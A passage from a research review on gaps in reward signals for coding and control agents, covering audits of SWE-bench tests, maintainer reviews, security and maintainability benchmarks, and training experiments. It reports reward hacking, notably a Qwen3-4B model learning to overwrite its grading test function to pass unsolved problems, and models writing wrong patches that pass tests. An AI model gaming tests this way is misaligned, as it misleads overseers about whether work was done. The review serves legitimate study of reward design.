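Rewards for controlling heating and ventilation are a useful comparison because comfort and energy use are standard terms in them. No audit of building rewards appears to be as detailed as the driving audits, but the published formulas are similar to one another. The default reward in *SINERGYM* (2024), a simulated testbed, combines energy consumption with thermal discomfort. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) uses comfort, cost and carbon emissions.

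Other rewards omit air quality, noise or visibility. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), the agent controls ventilation as well as temperature, but its reward covers only energy and temperature. If less ventilation saves energy, the agent earns more reward by letting the air go stale. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) also covers only thermal comfort and energy. The paper mentions quieter fans and a clear windscreen as possible additions, although being able to see out is more urgent for a driver than a comfortable temperature.

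Designers therefore sometimes include comfort and energy use. They seem to include whatever their field mainly works on, which for driving is arriving without a crash and for buildings is saving energy without making people too hot or cold. In both fields, they leave out secondary requirements. This fits Glinz's observation that engineers organise a system around one dominant concern, and it suggests that a requirement's distance from the main purpose may predict omission better than the label "non-functional" does.

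*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) leaves out humidity and air movement because the testbed lacks sensors for them. *Exploring Deep Reinforcement Learning for Holistic Smart Building Control* (2023), however, includes both visual comfort and air quality, using carbon dioxide as a proxy for air quality.

Designers sometimes leave a term out of the reward on purpose. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes designs that take air quality out of the reward and enforce a minimum level of ventilation whatever the agent does. An auditor who looked only at the reward would wrongly count this as an oversight.

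In robotics, language models now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. A model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. This process can correct a wrong weight, but it is less likely to add a requirement that nobody has mentioned.

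The comparison also exposed gaps in the benchmarks' own rewards, which the models never saw while writing theirs. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how natural their movement looked. In the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The study had only two raters, but they gave the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings of humanoid clips.

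A simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on its benchmark's main reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of what patients would want. Contact force is hard to see in a video, so a person or a model that judged the robot only by watching it could easily have approved.

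## Audits of the tests that reward coding agents

Unlike a hand-written formula, a reward based on tests is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so an auditor has to find out what the tests check.

### What published rewards measure

Masud and colleagues record which signals each paper in their survey uses, which allows a rough count for three common kinds of coding task.

| Task | Papers | Compiling and tests only | Other signals |
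|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Resolving a reported issue | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Repairing a faulty program | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the 18 papers use a signal other than compiling and passing tests, but they rarely use it to reward another quality of the code. One adds structural similarity to a reference solution, and another adds the quality of the model's reasoning. A third trains on tests alone and uses its extra signal only to choose between finished attempts. None of the additional signals the survey describes for these tasks measures security, speed or ease of maintenance.

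Other rewards in the survey do include such qualities, mostly when the research is about them. For example, one system for generating secure code uses a learned model to assess vulnerabilities. The audits of driving and heating rewards found that those rewards also tend to cover whatever the field mainly works on.

The count probably understates how common test-only rewards are, because Masud and colleagues excluded papers that use a generic success signal without analysing it. The count also doesn't measure what the tests check, which may include qualities such as security.

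### How a bug fix becomes a training task

Many of these tests come from the history of open-source projects, where someone reports a problem, called an issue, and a developer submits a fix with tests. Dataset builders give an agent the issue and the old code. The agent proposes changes to the code, called a patch, and the developer's tests, which the agent can't see, determine the reward. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and must now pass. Others passed before the fix and must still pass, so the reward partly covers the cross-cutting requirement that existing behaviour stay the same.

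Before accepting a task, builders usually check that the old code fails the tests and that the developer's fix passes them. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that these checks show only that the reward is attainable. The tests may still fail some correct patches and pass some wrong ones.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for wrong patches that pass the tests. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks that engineers had screened for faulty tests. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference fix, and asked it for patches that would pass without solving the issue.

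The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) had a wrong patch that passed the tests, as did 4 of 16 usable tasks from a training set called R2E-Gym. In a revision, Rajan ran the passing patches and the reference fixes on the same inputs. For three of the 14 tasks, the supposedly wrong patches differed from the reference fix only in trivial details, which leaves 11 tasks (22.4%). The R2E-Gym figure is now between two and four, because Rajan had not stored enough of the patches to settle two cases.

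These rates depend on which model searches for the patches. A stronger model found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 57.8% of the 49 tasks, or 32.0% when it could not see any of the reference fix. But a patch can behave differently and still be valid. Counting only differences in situations that the issue describes lowers the stronger model's rates to 21.8% and 10.2%, and the original model's rate to 8.2%.

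Rajan also compared how 134 publicly submitted systems had done on weak and sound tasks. In the June version, their pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty, and 123 of the 134 systems did better on the weak tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the systems attempted the same 49 tasks from only two software projects. If the 14 tasks happen to be easier for an unrelated reason, nearly every system will do better on them, so a confidence interval that treats the 134 systems as independent evidence is much too narrow.

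The revision deals with this by repeatedly labelling random tasks of matching difficulty as "weak". These random labels produce a gap of 14.1 points or more about 8% of the time. For the 11 confirmed tasks, the gap is only 7.6 points, which random labels match a quarter of the time. The tasks on which the stronger model succeeded show a gap of 28.6 points, far more than chance would produce, but most of that gap arises simply because models can pass these tasks. After adjusting for this and combining three runs, Rajan still finds a modest difference (p = 0.014).

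*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of two larger audits of training sets, examined 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix. An AI agent wrote plausible wrong patches and scored them exactly as training would. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary attempts by a small model on tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests, 26.1% broke something that had worked before. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script demonstrated the damage. They could not reach a verdict on another 37.3%. The tests for existing behaviour therefore give only partial protection. The study can't show whether the requirement to preserve existing behaviour fares worse than others, because its method detects only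 this kind of fault.

Some of these errors have reached real training data. Rajan examined 873 patches from a collection that researchers had selected for passing the tests and then used to train a coding model. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix in a situation that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong and most of the others that behaved differently to be harmless variations. Under the same procedure, 5.4% of patches in training data from R2E-Gym were judged wrong. No person checked these judgements, and a second model's review would raise the first collection's rate to as much as 10.5%.

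The wrong patches show what the tests left unchecked. In one task, the tests did not check whether a login service still required an encrypted connection, and in another, whether a cookie stayed confined to a single subdomain. In a third task, the program loaded only 400 of its 589 language definitions and still passed. Rajan did not sort the faults by class, but the first two are security faults and the third is functional.

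Most of these requirements were not especially hard to check. For 290 of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan has now confirmed in the first collection, an automated process produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. This is evidence against the explanation that test writers leave out requirements that are hard to test, although testing for a known mistake is much easier than foreseeing it. Automatically written tests also need checking, because in one of Rajan's experiments the correct fix failed 61.9% of them.

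Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong also depend on what counts as wrong. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Rajan found that 542 of 1,344 passing patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. After several rounds of review, models confirmed only 12 errors (0.9% of passing patches), which Rajan calls a lower bound. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different attempts but found discrepancies about equally often, so much of the disagreement may be about which discrepancies are faults.

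### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI has published two audits of coding benchmarks, and both found many tests with the opposite fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. For one of these tasks, the tests covered three bugs that a developer had fixed at once, but the description included only one.

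Because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, this audit was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a broader audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It describes four types of fault:

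- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent can't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete solutions pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Of these, only low coverage means that the reward omits a requirement. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, it was the label that engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both figures may be too low, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, where unfair failures are easier to find than undeserved passes. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

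| Audit | Method | Tests too lax | Tests too strict, or requirements unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Engineers reviewed 138 often-failed tasks | No figure | 54.3% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Engineers or agents reviewed 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 9.4% or 4.1% | No separate figure |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Models tried to write wrong patches for 49 tasks | 22.4% to 57.8% | Not examined |
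| Liu and colleagues, three training sets | An agent wrote wrong patches for 17,861 tasks | 30.0% | 22.6% too strict or off target, 6.9% with unstated requirements |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Models wrote alternative fixes and looked for damage in passing patches | 52% of tasks with a passing patch | 55% |

The datasets can't be ranked because the audits used such different methods, but strict tests and unstated requirements are clearly common. Besides leaving requirements out, these tests enforce things that nobody asked for and that users may not care about, so some correct patches fail.

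Both faults may have the same cause. A developer who writes tests for a finished fix wants to confirm that this fix works and keeps working. The tests may therefore depend on the fix's function names and exact messages, and miss mistakes that the developer didn't make. Liu and colleagues and OpenAI both give similar explanations. If they are right, the gaps depend on which mistakes the developer had in mind, and functional requirements should have gaps too, which the audits confirm.

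The audits can't show whether tests miss non-functional requirements even more often than functional ones. Rajan and Zhang and colleagues mainly compare a patch's behavior with that of the reference fix, so a slow or tangled patch that produces the same results would usually count as correct. Maintainers who review passing patches do consider non-functional requirements.

Overly strict tests can also train models to do the wrong thing. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue specifies a warning about an outdated feature but not the warning's wording, while a hidden test requires the developer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Training with GRPO would then reinforce guessing the sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained models on audited tasks, most of which had needed no repair.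 These models scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original mix.

### Scoring only what the request states

A designer can prevent unfair failures by scoring only what the request states. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for small interactive web applications in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*. They instruct a language model to turn each request into a rubric, taking requirements only from the text and not adding typical features, such as saving data or validating input, unless the text mentions them. On its own, this rule looks like a decision to leave robustness out of the reward.

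The rest of the process narrows this omission. Before writing the rubric, the model rewrites the request to settle ambiguities that could affect the score, and the agent works from the same rewritten text. Jin and colleagues do this to avoid scoring the agent on criteria it can't see, the fault OpenAI found in many benchmark tasks. They also build their training requests from 12 categories of capability, including persistence, edge cases and input validation, so agents can earn reward for saving data or validating input when a request calls for it.

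The judge, another language model, also has some discretion. Under its instructions, it should not penalise a missing feature that is "neither explicitly requested, implied by the query, nor necessary", which suggests that implied needs can count. But each deduction for an unmet requirement must name an item in the rubric, so the code loses no points for missing an implied need that has no item of its own, unless the judge attaches that need to another item. The judge also reads the code without running it, so it may miss faults that appear only in use.

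Suppose someone asks for a to-do list app but doesn't mention saving the list. An app that loses the list whenever the user reloads the page can earn the full reward. The agent may learn to save data when asked, but this reward doesn't train it to recognise when users expect this without asking. The requirements this reward misses then depend on what people leave out of their requests.

Designers can also keep a requirement in the tests and add it to the request. Liu and colleagues rewrote 1,233 issues this way. Zhang and colleagues attempted 588 such repairs, of which 184 passed their checks. On the repaired tasks, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues left a requirement unstated if an agent could infer it from the existing code, such as a naming convention. This exception seems sensible, since working out a project's conventions is part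 of a developer's job.

### Prices and pass rates

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI about how companies build and buy training environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 per task on computing during training, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money on computing than it saves on the purchase price.

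These budgets are large enough to cover some checking. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version in which they repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. That is about 33 minutes per task in the original benchmark, or $55 at an assumed $100 an hour. Even after this work, Rajan still found wrong patches that passed in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Automated checks can be cheaper. Rajan's comparison of the 873 training patches with their reference fixes cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents each, excluding the researcher's time.

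People in the industry describe management as the main difficulty. Several told Barber and Denain that it is hard to maintain quality while producing more tasks, because someone has to supervise contractors and check their work. They regard resistance to reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task, as the most important mark of quality, and say that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. So they mainly look for gaps in their graders that let an agent avoid the task. One researcher remarked that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. Barber and Denain note that many coding tasks have no clear criterion for telling such solutions apart. A founder added that AI companies concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, which fits the view that designers reward whatever is easy to measure. The interviews are anonymous, and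 some interviewees sell environments, so the interviews are better evidence of what the industry worries about than of what its tests cover.

Targets for pass rates may also discourage thorough tests. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a task in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, because training learns nothing from a task that always fails. Suppose that a model passes the six upload tests in 10% of its attempts. A designer then adds the five cheap checks those tests lacked, such as the malicious file name and the full disk. If the model satisfies each new check half the time, independently of the others, its pass rate falls to

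0.10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.3%.

The more complete test suite makes the task look too hard to be useful. Partial credit can help. When Jin and colleagues rewarded only applications that met every rubric item, reinforcement learning raised their model's benchmark pass rate from 26.85% to 27.00%. With graded rewards it reached 33.00%, but they require someone to decide how much each requirement counts.

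## What reviewers find in work that passed the tests

Comparing a patch's behaviour with that of a reference fix seldom reveals non-functional faults, but people who read the code can object to any kind of fault. In open-source projects, developers called maintainers review patches and decide which to accept, or "merge". When they reject a patch that passed every test, their reasons show which requirements the tests left out.

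### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is an early comparison of tests with human review. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none, including the four that had passed the tests, could be merged without substantial extra work.

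| Fault | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |
| The core function is wrong | 100% | 25% |

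Patches that passed had far fewer errors in their core functionality, but otherwise they were about as faulty as the patches that failed. A reward based on these tests would therefore favour working code but barely distinguish documented from undocumented code. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The project's 26 tests for it check such things as whether cutting "hello" from position 0 to 3 gives "hel", which doesn't depend on whether the function has a manual page.

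Four patches are a small sample, since a fault that occurs in half of all passing patches would appear in all four about one time in 16. METR also points out that both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software needs, and that its agent was basic. The faults were mostly small. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third as long as the original developer spent on the whole task.

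### What maintainers rejected

In a larger review from March 2026, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

Maintainers disagree with one another, so the review also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were still not fit to merge, and acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

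The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the reported problem. The last group confirms that tests miss functional requirements too, as the audits with deliberately wrong patches had found.

The problems reviewers found in passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

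The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, a fault METR's staff had found in all four passing patches, so the review was lenient in that respect. Its tasks were also much smaller, which may explain why some AI patches were now acceptable. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier review.

The researchers don't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The agents submitted once, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the quality problems. Both caveats limit what we can conclude about the models' abilities, but the review's evidence about the tests still holds because these patches passed them as they stood.

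Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, which suggests the gap between them is growing. But among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the trend may not be real.

### When mergeability is the score

A benchmark can also include maintainers' standards in its score, as FrontierCode does. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. Each model's result is its average rubric score over five attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how such comparisons turn out.

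Kadam ran 13 current models on version 1.1 and separated correctness from quality. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a correct solution in 59.2% of cases but scored 53.1% overall, so it lost 6.1 points for imperfect quality, or about a tenth of the credit its correct solutions could have earned. For the ten strongest models, this share was between 8% and 14%.

That sounds much better than having half of the passing patches rejected. The models are newer, which probably explains part of the difference, but the scoring also matters. A confusing function loses only a few points under a rubric but may lead a maintainer to reject the whole patch.

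Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October 2026.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The last four models were 5 to 8 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and are 17 to 22 points behind on the new one. Cognition changed several things at once. The criteria are stricter about correctness as well as design, the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, and the tasks now include security patches and speed improvements. Any of these changes could have widened the gap, so it doesn't establish that the four models neglect quality or that the old version hid this. From its own experience with coding agents, Cognition reports that models have trouble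 inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

### Security of working code

Security is easier to study separately, because researchers can attack a finished program and see whether the attack works. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks. In each task, a model writes the server side of an application. Functional tests check whether the program works, and prepared attacks test its security. Kadam reports that the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

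Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took 186 feature requests from real projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of them but secure code for only 11.8%, and adding hints about the vulnerability to the request didn't solve the problem. Kadam has since run newer models on the same benchmark, SusVibes. The first row of the table below comes from the original study and the others from Kadam. The last column is calculated from the other two.

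| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.6% | 4.9% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.4% | 42.2% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2% | 50.1% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 40% |

The difference between the first two columns is a poor guide to progress, because a model that produces few working solutions can have only a few insecure ones. The difference is 25 points for gpt-oss-120b, an older open model that produces few, and 38 points for Opus 5.5, a stronger model. The insecure share of working solutions has fallen by about half since Claude 4 Sonnet, although the two studies may have used different agent software. It is still 40% for the best model in the table.

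The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. These tasks suit the question here because an ordinary functional test gives the same result whether or not the agent repeats the vulnerability.

### Speed and the effect of capability

Kadam also correlated the 13 models' success on recent programming contests with several measures of code quality. Models that did better on the contests had fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96, on a scale from −1 to 1) and fewer security warnings (−0.97). They also did better when programs had to be both correct and resistant to attack (0.97 on BaxBench).

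Efficiency was the exception, correlating only weakly with contest success. The correlation was 0.22 for a measure that counts the processor instructions a program needs and ranks it against reference solutions, and 0.15 for one based on running time. Opus 5.5 solved 70% of the contest problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 22%, but gpt-oss-120b scored slightly better on instruction counts, at 79.4 to 78.1.

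This result applies to short functions. On two benchmarks where the task is to make an existing project faster, scores correlate strongly with success on long coding tasks (0.95 and 0.98). Because these tasks ask for speed, it is in effect a functional requirement. The strongest models still fall well short of human experts, with Opus 5.5 achieving only about 54% of the experts' speed-up on one of the two benchmarks.

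Prompting models to write efficient code may not make the code faster. Kadam also tried adding this instruction, but instruction counts didn't clearly improve for any of four models and clearly got worse for one. The result may not apply to agents that work on a whole project, because they can run the program and time it, while a model that writes a function in one go can't. Short functions may also leave little room for improvement, as all 13 models had efficiency scores between 73 and 80.

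### Code that the agent has to extend

Poor structure often does no harm until somebody has to add a feature, so tests on a single task are unlikely to reveal it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents extend their own programs, across 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do, and the agent decides how to organise the code.

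Their measure of structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a mass,

mass = C × √L,

where L is its number of lines and C counts the independent routes through it, which increase with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the mass of all functions with C above 10, divided by the total mass.

Suppose a program has one large function with C = 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with C = 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. The agent now needs to add a feature. If it puts ten more branches into the large function, which grows to 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/560, or 64%. If it writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 200/460, or 43%. Both versions may pass the same tests.

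Erosion rose during the problem in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5% of runs.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison is rough because each benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a change to a real project may be tiny. The quality measures also include code that failed tests, and the best agent passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the steps.

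The erosion levels are already out of date. In Kadam's later runs, erosion averaged 0.33 for Opus 5.5 and 0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, about the same as in the human projects. These averages cover whole runs, so they don't show whether the code still gets worse with each extension.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that lists bad habits to avoid. It lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, so the model could write better-structured code than it did by default. With the prompt, most models' code started out better but still got worse from one step to the next.

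The same prompt lowered the share of steps at which GPT-5.5 passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. The share fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and did not fall for GPT-5.3 Codex. If the drop is real, a reward based only on tests would actively favour the messier way of working, because it passes more often. The evidence is weak, since the drop for GPT-5.5 amounts to 11 steps out of 196.

### What researchers measure and what practitioners want

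Like the tests, studies that try to improve AI-written code leave many qualities unmeasured. Of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, 335 targeted efficiency, 182 security, and 130 readability or maintainability. 526 measured whether the code was still correct, but only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. A technique that makes code more secure may make it harder to read, and most of the studies did not check for such side effects.

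*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reports on two workshops with 15 participants from seven organisations, including three of the paper's authors. The practitioners' main concern was maintainability, especially in large systems with components 10 to 15 years old. They worried that quickly generated code would save time now but create more work later. They also considered safety important, but usually dealt with it at the level of the whole system.

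Sun and colleagues contrast this with 109 research papers on the quality of generated code, where security accounts for 33.6% of the topics, efficiency for 23.3% and maintainability for 17.2%. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because Sun and colleagues count readability (12.9%) and modularity (1.7%) separately from maintainability. Together the three make up 31.8%, almost as much as security. Reliability is more clearly neglected, at 5.2%. The workshops were also small, and each began with a presentation of the literature review, which may have influenced the discussion.

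In their view, the researchers made these choices because existing tools can measure security, efficiency and some aspects of maintainability from the code alone, while reliability, compatibility and usability depend on the surrounding system or its users. This is the rival explanation for gaps in rewards, that people measure what is easy to measure, applied to research.

Difficulty of measurement is a convincing explanation for why reward signals leave out maintainability. Workshop participants said they found maintainability hard to measure, and automatic substitutes can mislead. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of fault. Another study in the review found practically no correlation (0.02) between a model's and people's ratings of the readability of Python code. When Kadam had four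 models revise their code in response to scanners like CodeQL, maintainability warnings fell by more than 60%, yet a model judge preferred code chosen from four ordinary attempts. Adding a scanner to the reward would cover only part of the requirement.

The explanation is weaker for security, because the attacks in BaxBench run automatically, like functional tests, and a verifier could include them. But someone with security expertise has to write them, which may discourage a designer who needs thousands of tasks.

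### Is the reward to blame?

Faults in passing work prove that the tests omit something, but not that training on such tests produced the faults. METR raises the possibility that reinforcement learning with automatic scoring makes models better at what such scoring can measure than at other things, but METR couldn't test this in its review.

Models may have picked up these faults from people. Human programmers had written vulnerable code for every feature in SusVibes, and no reward signal caused that. Erosion also rose in just over half of the human projects, and the maintainers rejected 32% of human patches that had previously been accepted. A model trained only to imitate human code would probably show many of the same weaknesses.

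The improvement from weaker to stronger models is also hard to interpret. In the survey by Masud and colleagues, rewards for common coding tasks hardly ever measured security or maintainability. If models improved only at what their rewards measured, those two qualities should not have risen so closely with capability. Developers may be using unpublished rewards, or the skill that produces correct code may also produce cleaner and safer code. A stronger agent may also neglect a quality as much as before and still do better on it, as in the earlier example with a budget of effort.

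If a model learned its faults from human code, they should be present before reinforcement learning begins, and training on tests should leave them roughly unchanged. If the reward causes the faults, the model should get worse at meeting requirements the tests omit as its pass rate rises, or at least improve less than it would if the reward included them.

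## Training experiments with a requirement missing from the reward

Researchers can use training runs to separate these explanations, because they can measure a quality before and after training and change the reward while keeping the model and tasks the same. Ideally, they would train two copies of a model, one with the requirement in its reward and one without. Few published experiments make this comparison. Most show only that a quality declined when the reward didn't include it.

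### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested their nine faulty rewards in four simulations. The agents drove automated cars on a highway, set a city's COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent trained on a faulty reward, and the researchers then scored its behaviour with the reward they considered correct. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

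Larger networks scored lower on the correct reward in five of the nine cases. In the researchers' own categories, these were one of the four misweightings, three of the four wrong ontologies and the only wrong scope. The table regroups the nine cases by whether the reward leaves out a requirement entirely.

| Fault | Simulation | What is wrong with the reward | Larger networks did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
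| Omission | COVID | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Yes |
| Omission | Insulin | Ignores the cost of treatment | Yes |
| Omission | Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes |
| Wrong stand-in | Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes |
| Wrong stand-in | Riverraid | Surviving with few shots replaces scoring points | No |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
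| Misweighting | Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No |
| Misweighting | COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | No |
| Misweighting | Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |

All three omissions did harm, but only one of the four misweightings did. That fits the theory, but nine hand-picked faults can't establish how often each kind does harm. Whether the insulin reward is faulty depends on who is paying. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more overall, but a well-insured patient might gladly accept that cost.

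In Riverraid, putting too little weight on smooth movement did harm with longer training, although it had looked harmless because larger networks did no worse. The training reward and the correct reward rose together at first, and then the correct one fell.

In four of the five harmful cases, the decline came suddenly at a certain network size. When the traffic reward measured average speed, small networks merged the automated car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck there. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen no sign of this.

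Comparing the two rewards directly would not have helped much either, because they were positively correlated in every case but one, including most of the harmful ones. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On at least one task, every detector scored below 60% on an accuracy measure where guessing gives 50%.

These experiments compare larger and smaller agents trained on the same faulty reward. The smaller agents show that better behaviour was possible, but the experiments don't include agents of the same size trained on the correct reward.

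### The same training with a loophole open and closed

In a small open-source training environment, Qwen3-4B, an open language model, solves difficult programming problems, and a test function decides whether each solution passes. A flaw lets the model's answer define a function with the same name, which then replaces the real tests. The prompt mentions the function's name but not the flaw. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of attempts.

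After 200 training steps with the flaw present, the model replaced the tests without solving the problem in about 79% of attempts. In another 14%, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. When the model trained on the same problems with the flaw fixed, the rate stayed at about zero. This is clear evidence that a gap in the reward caused this behavior.

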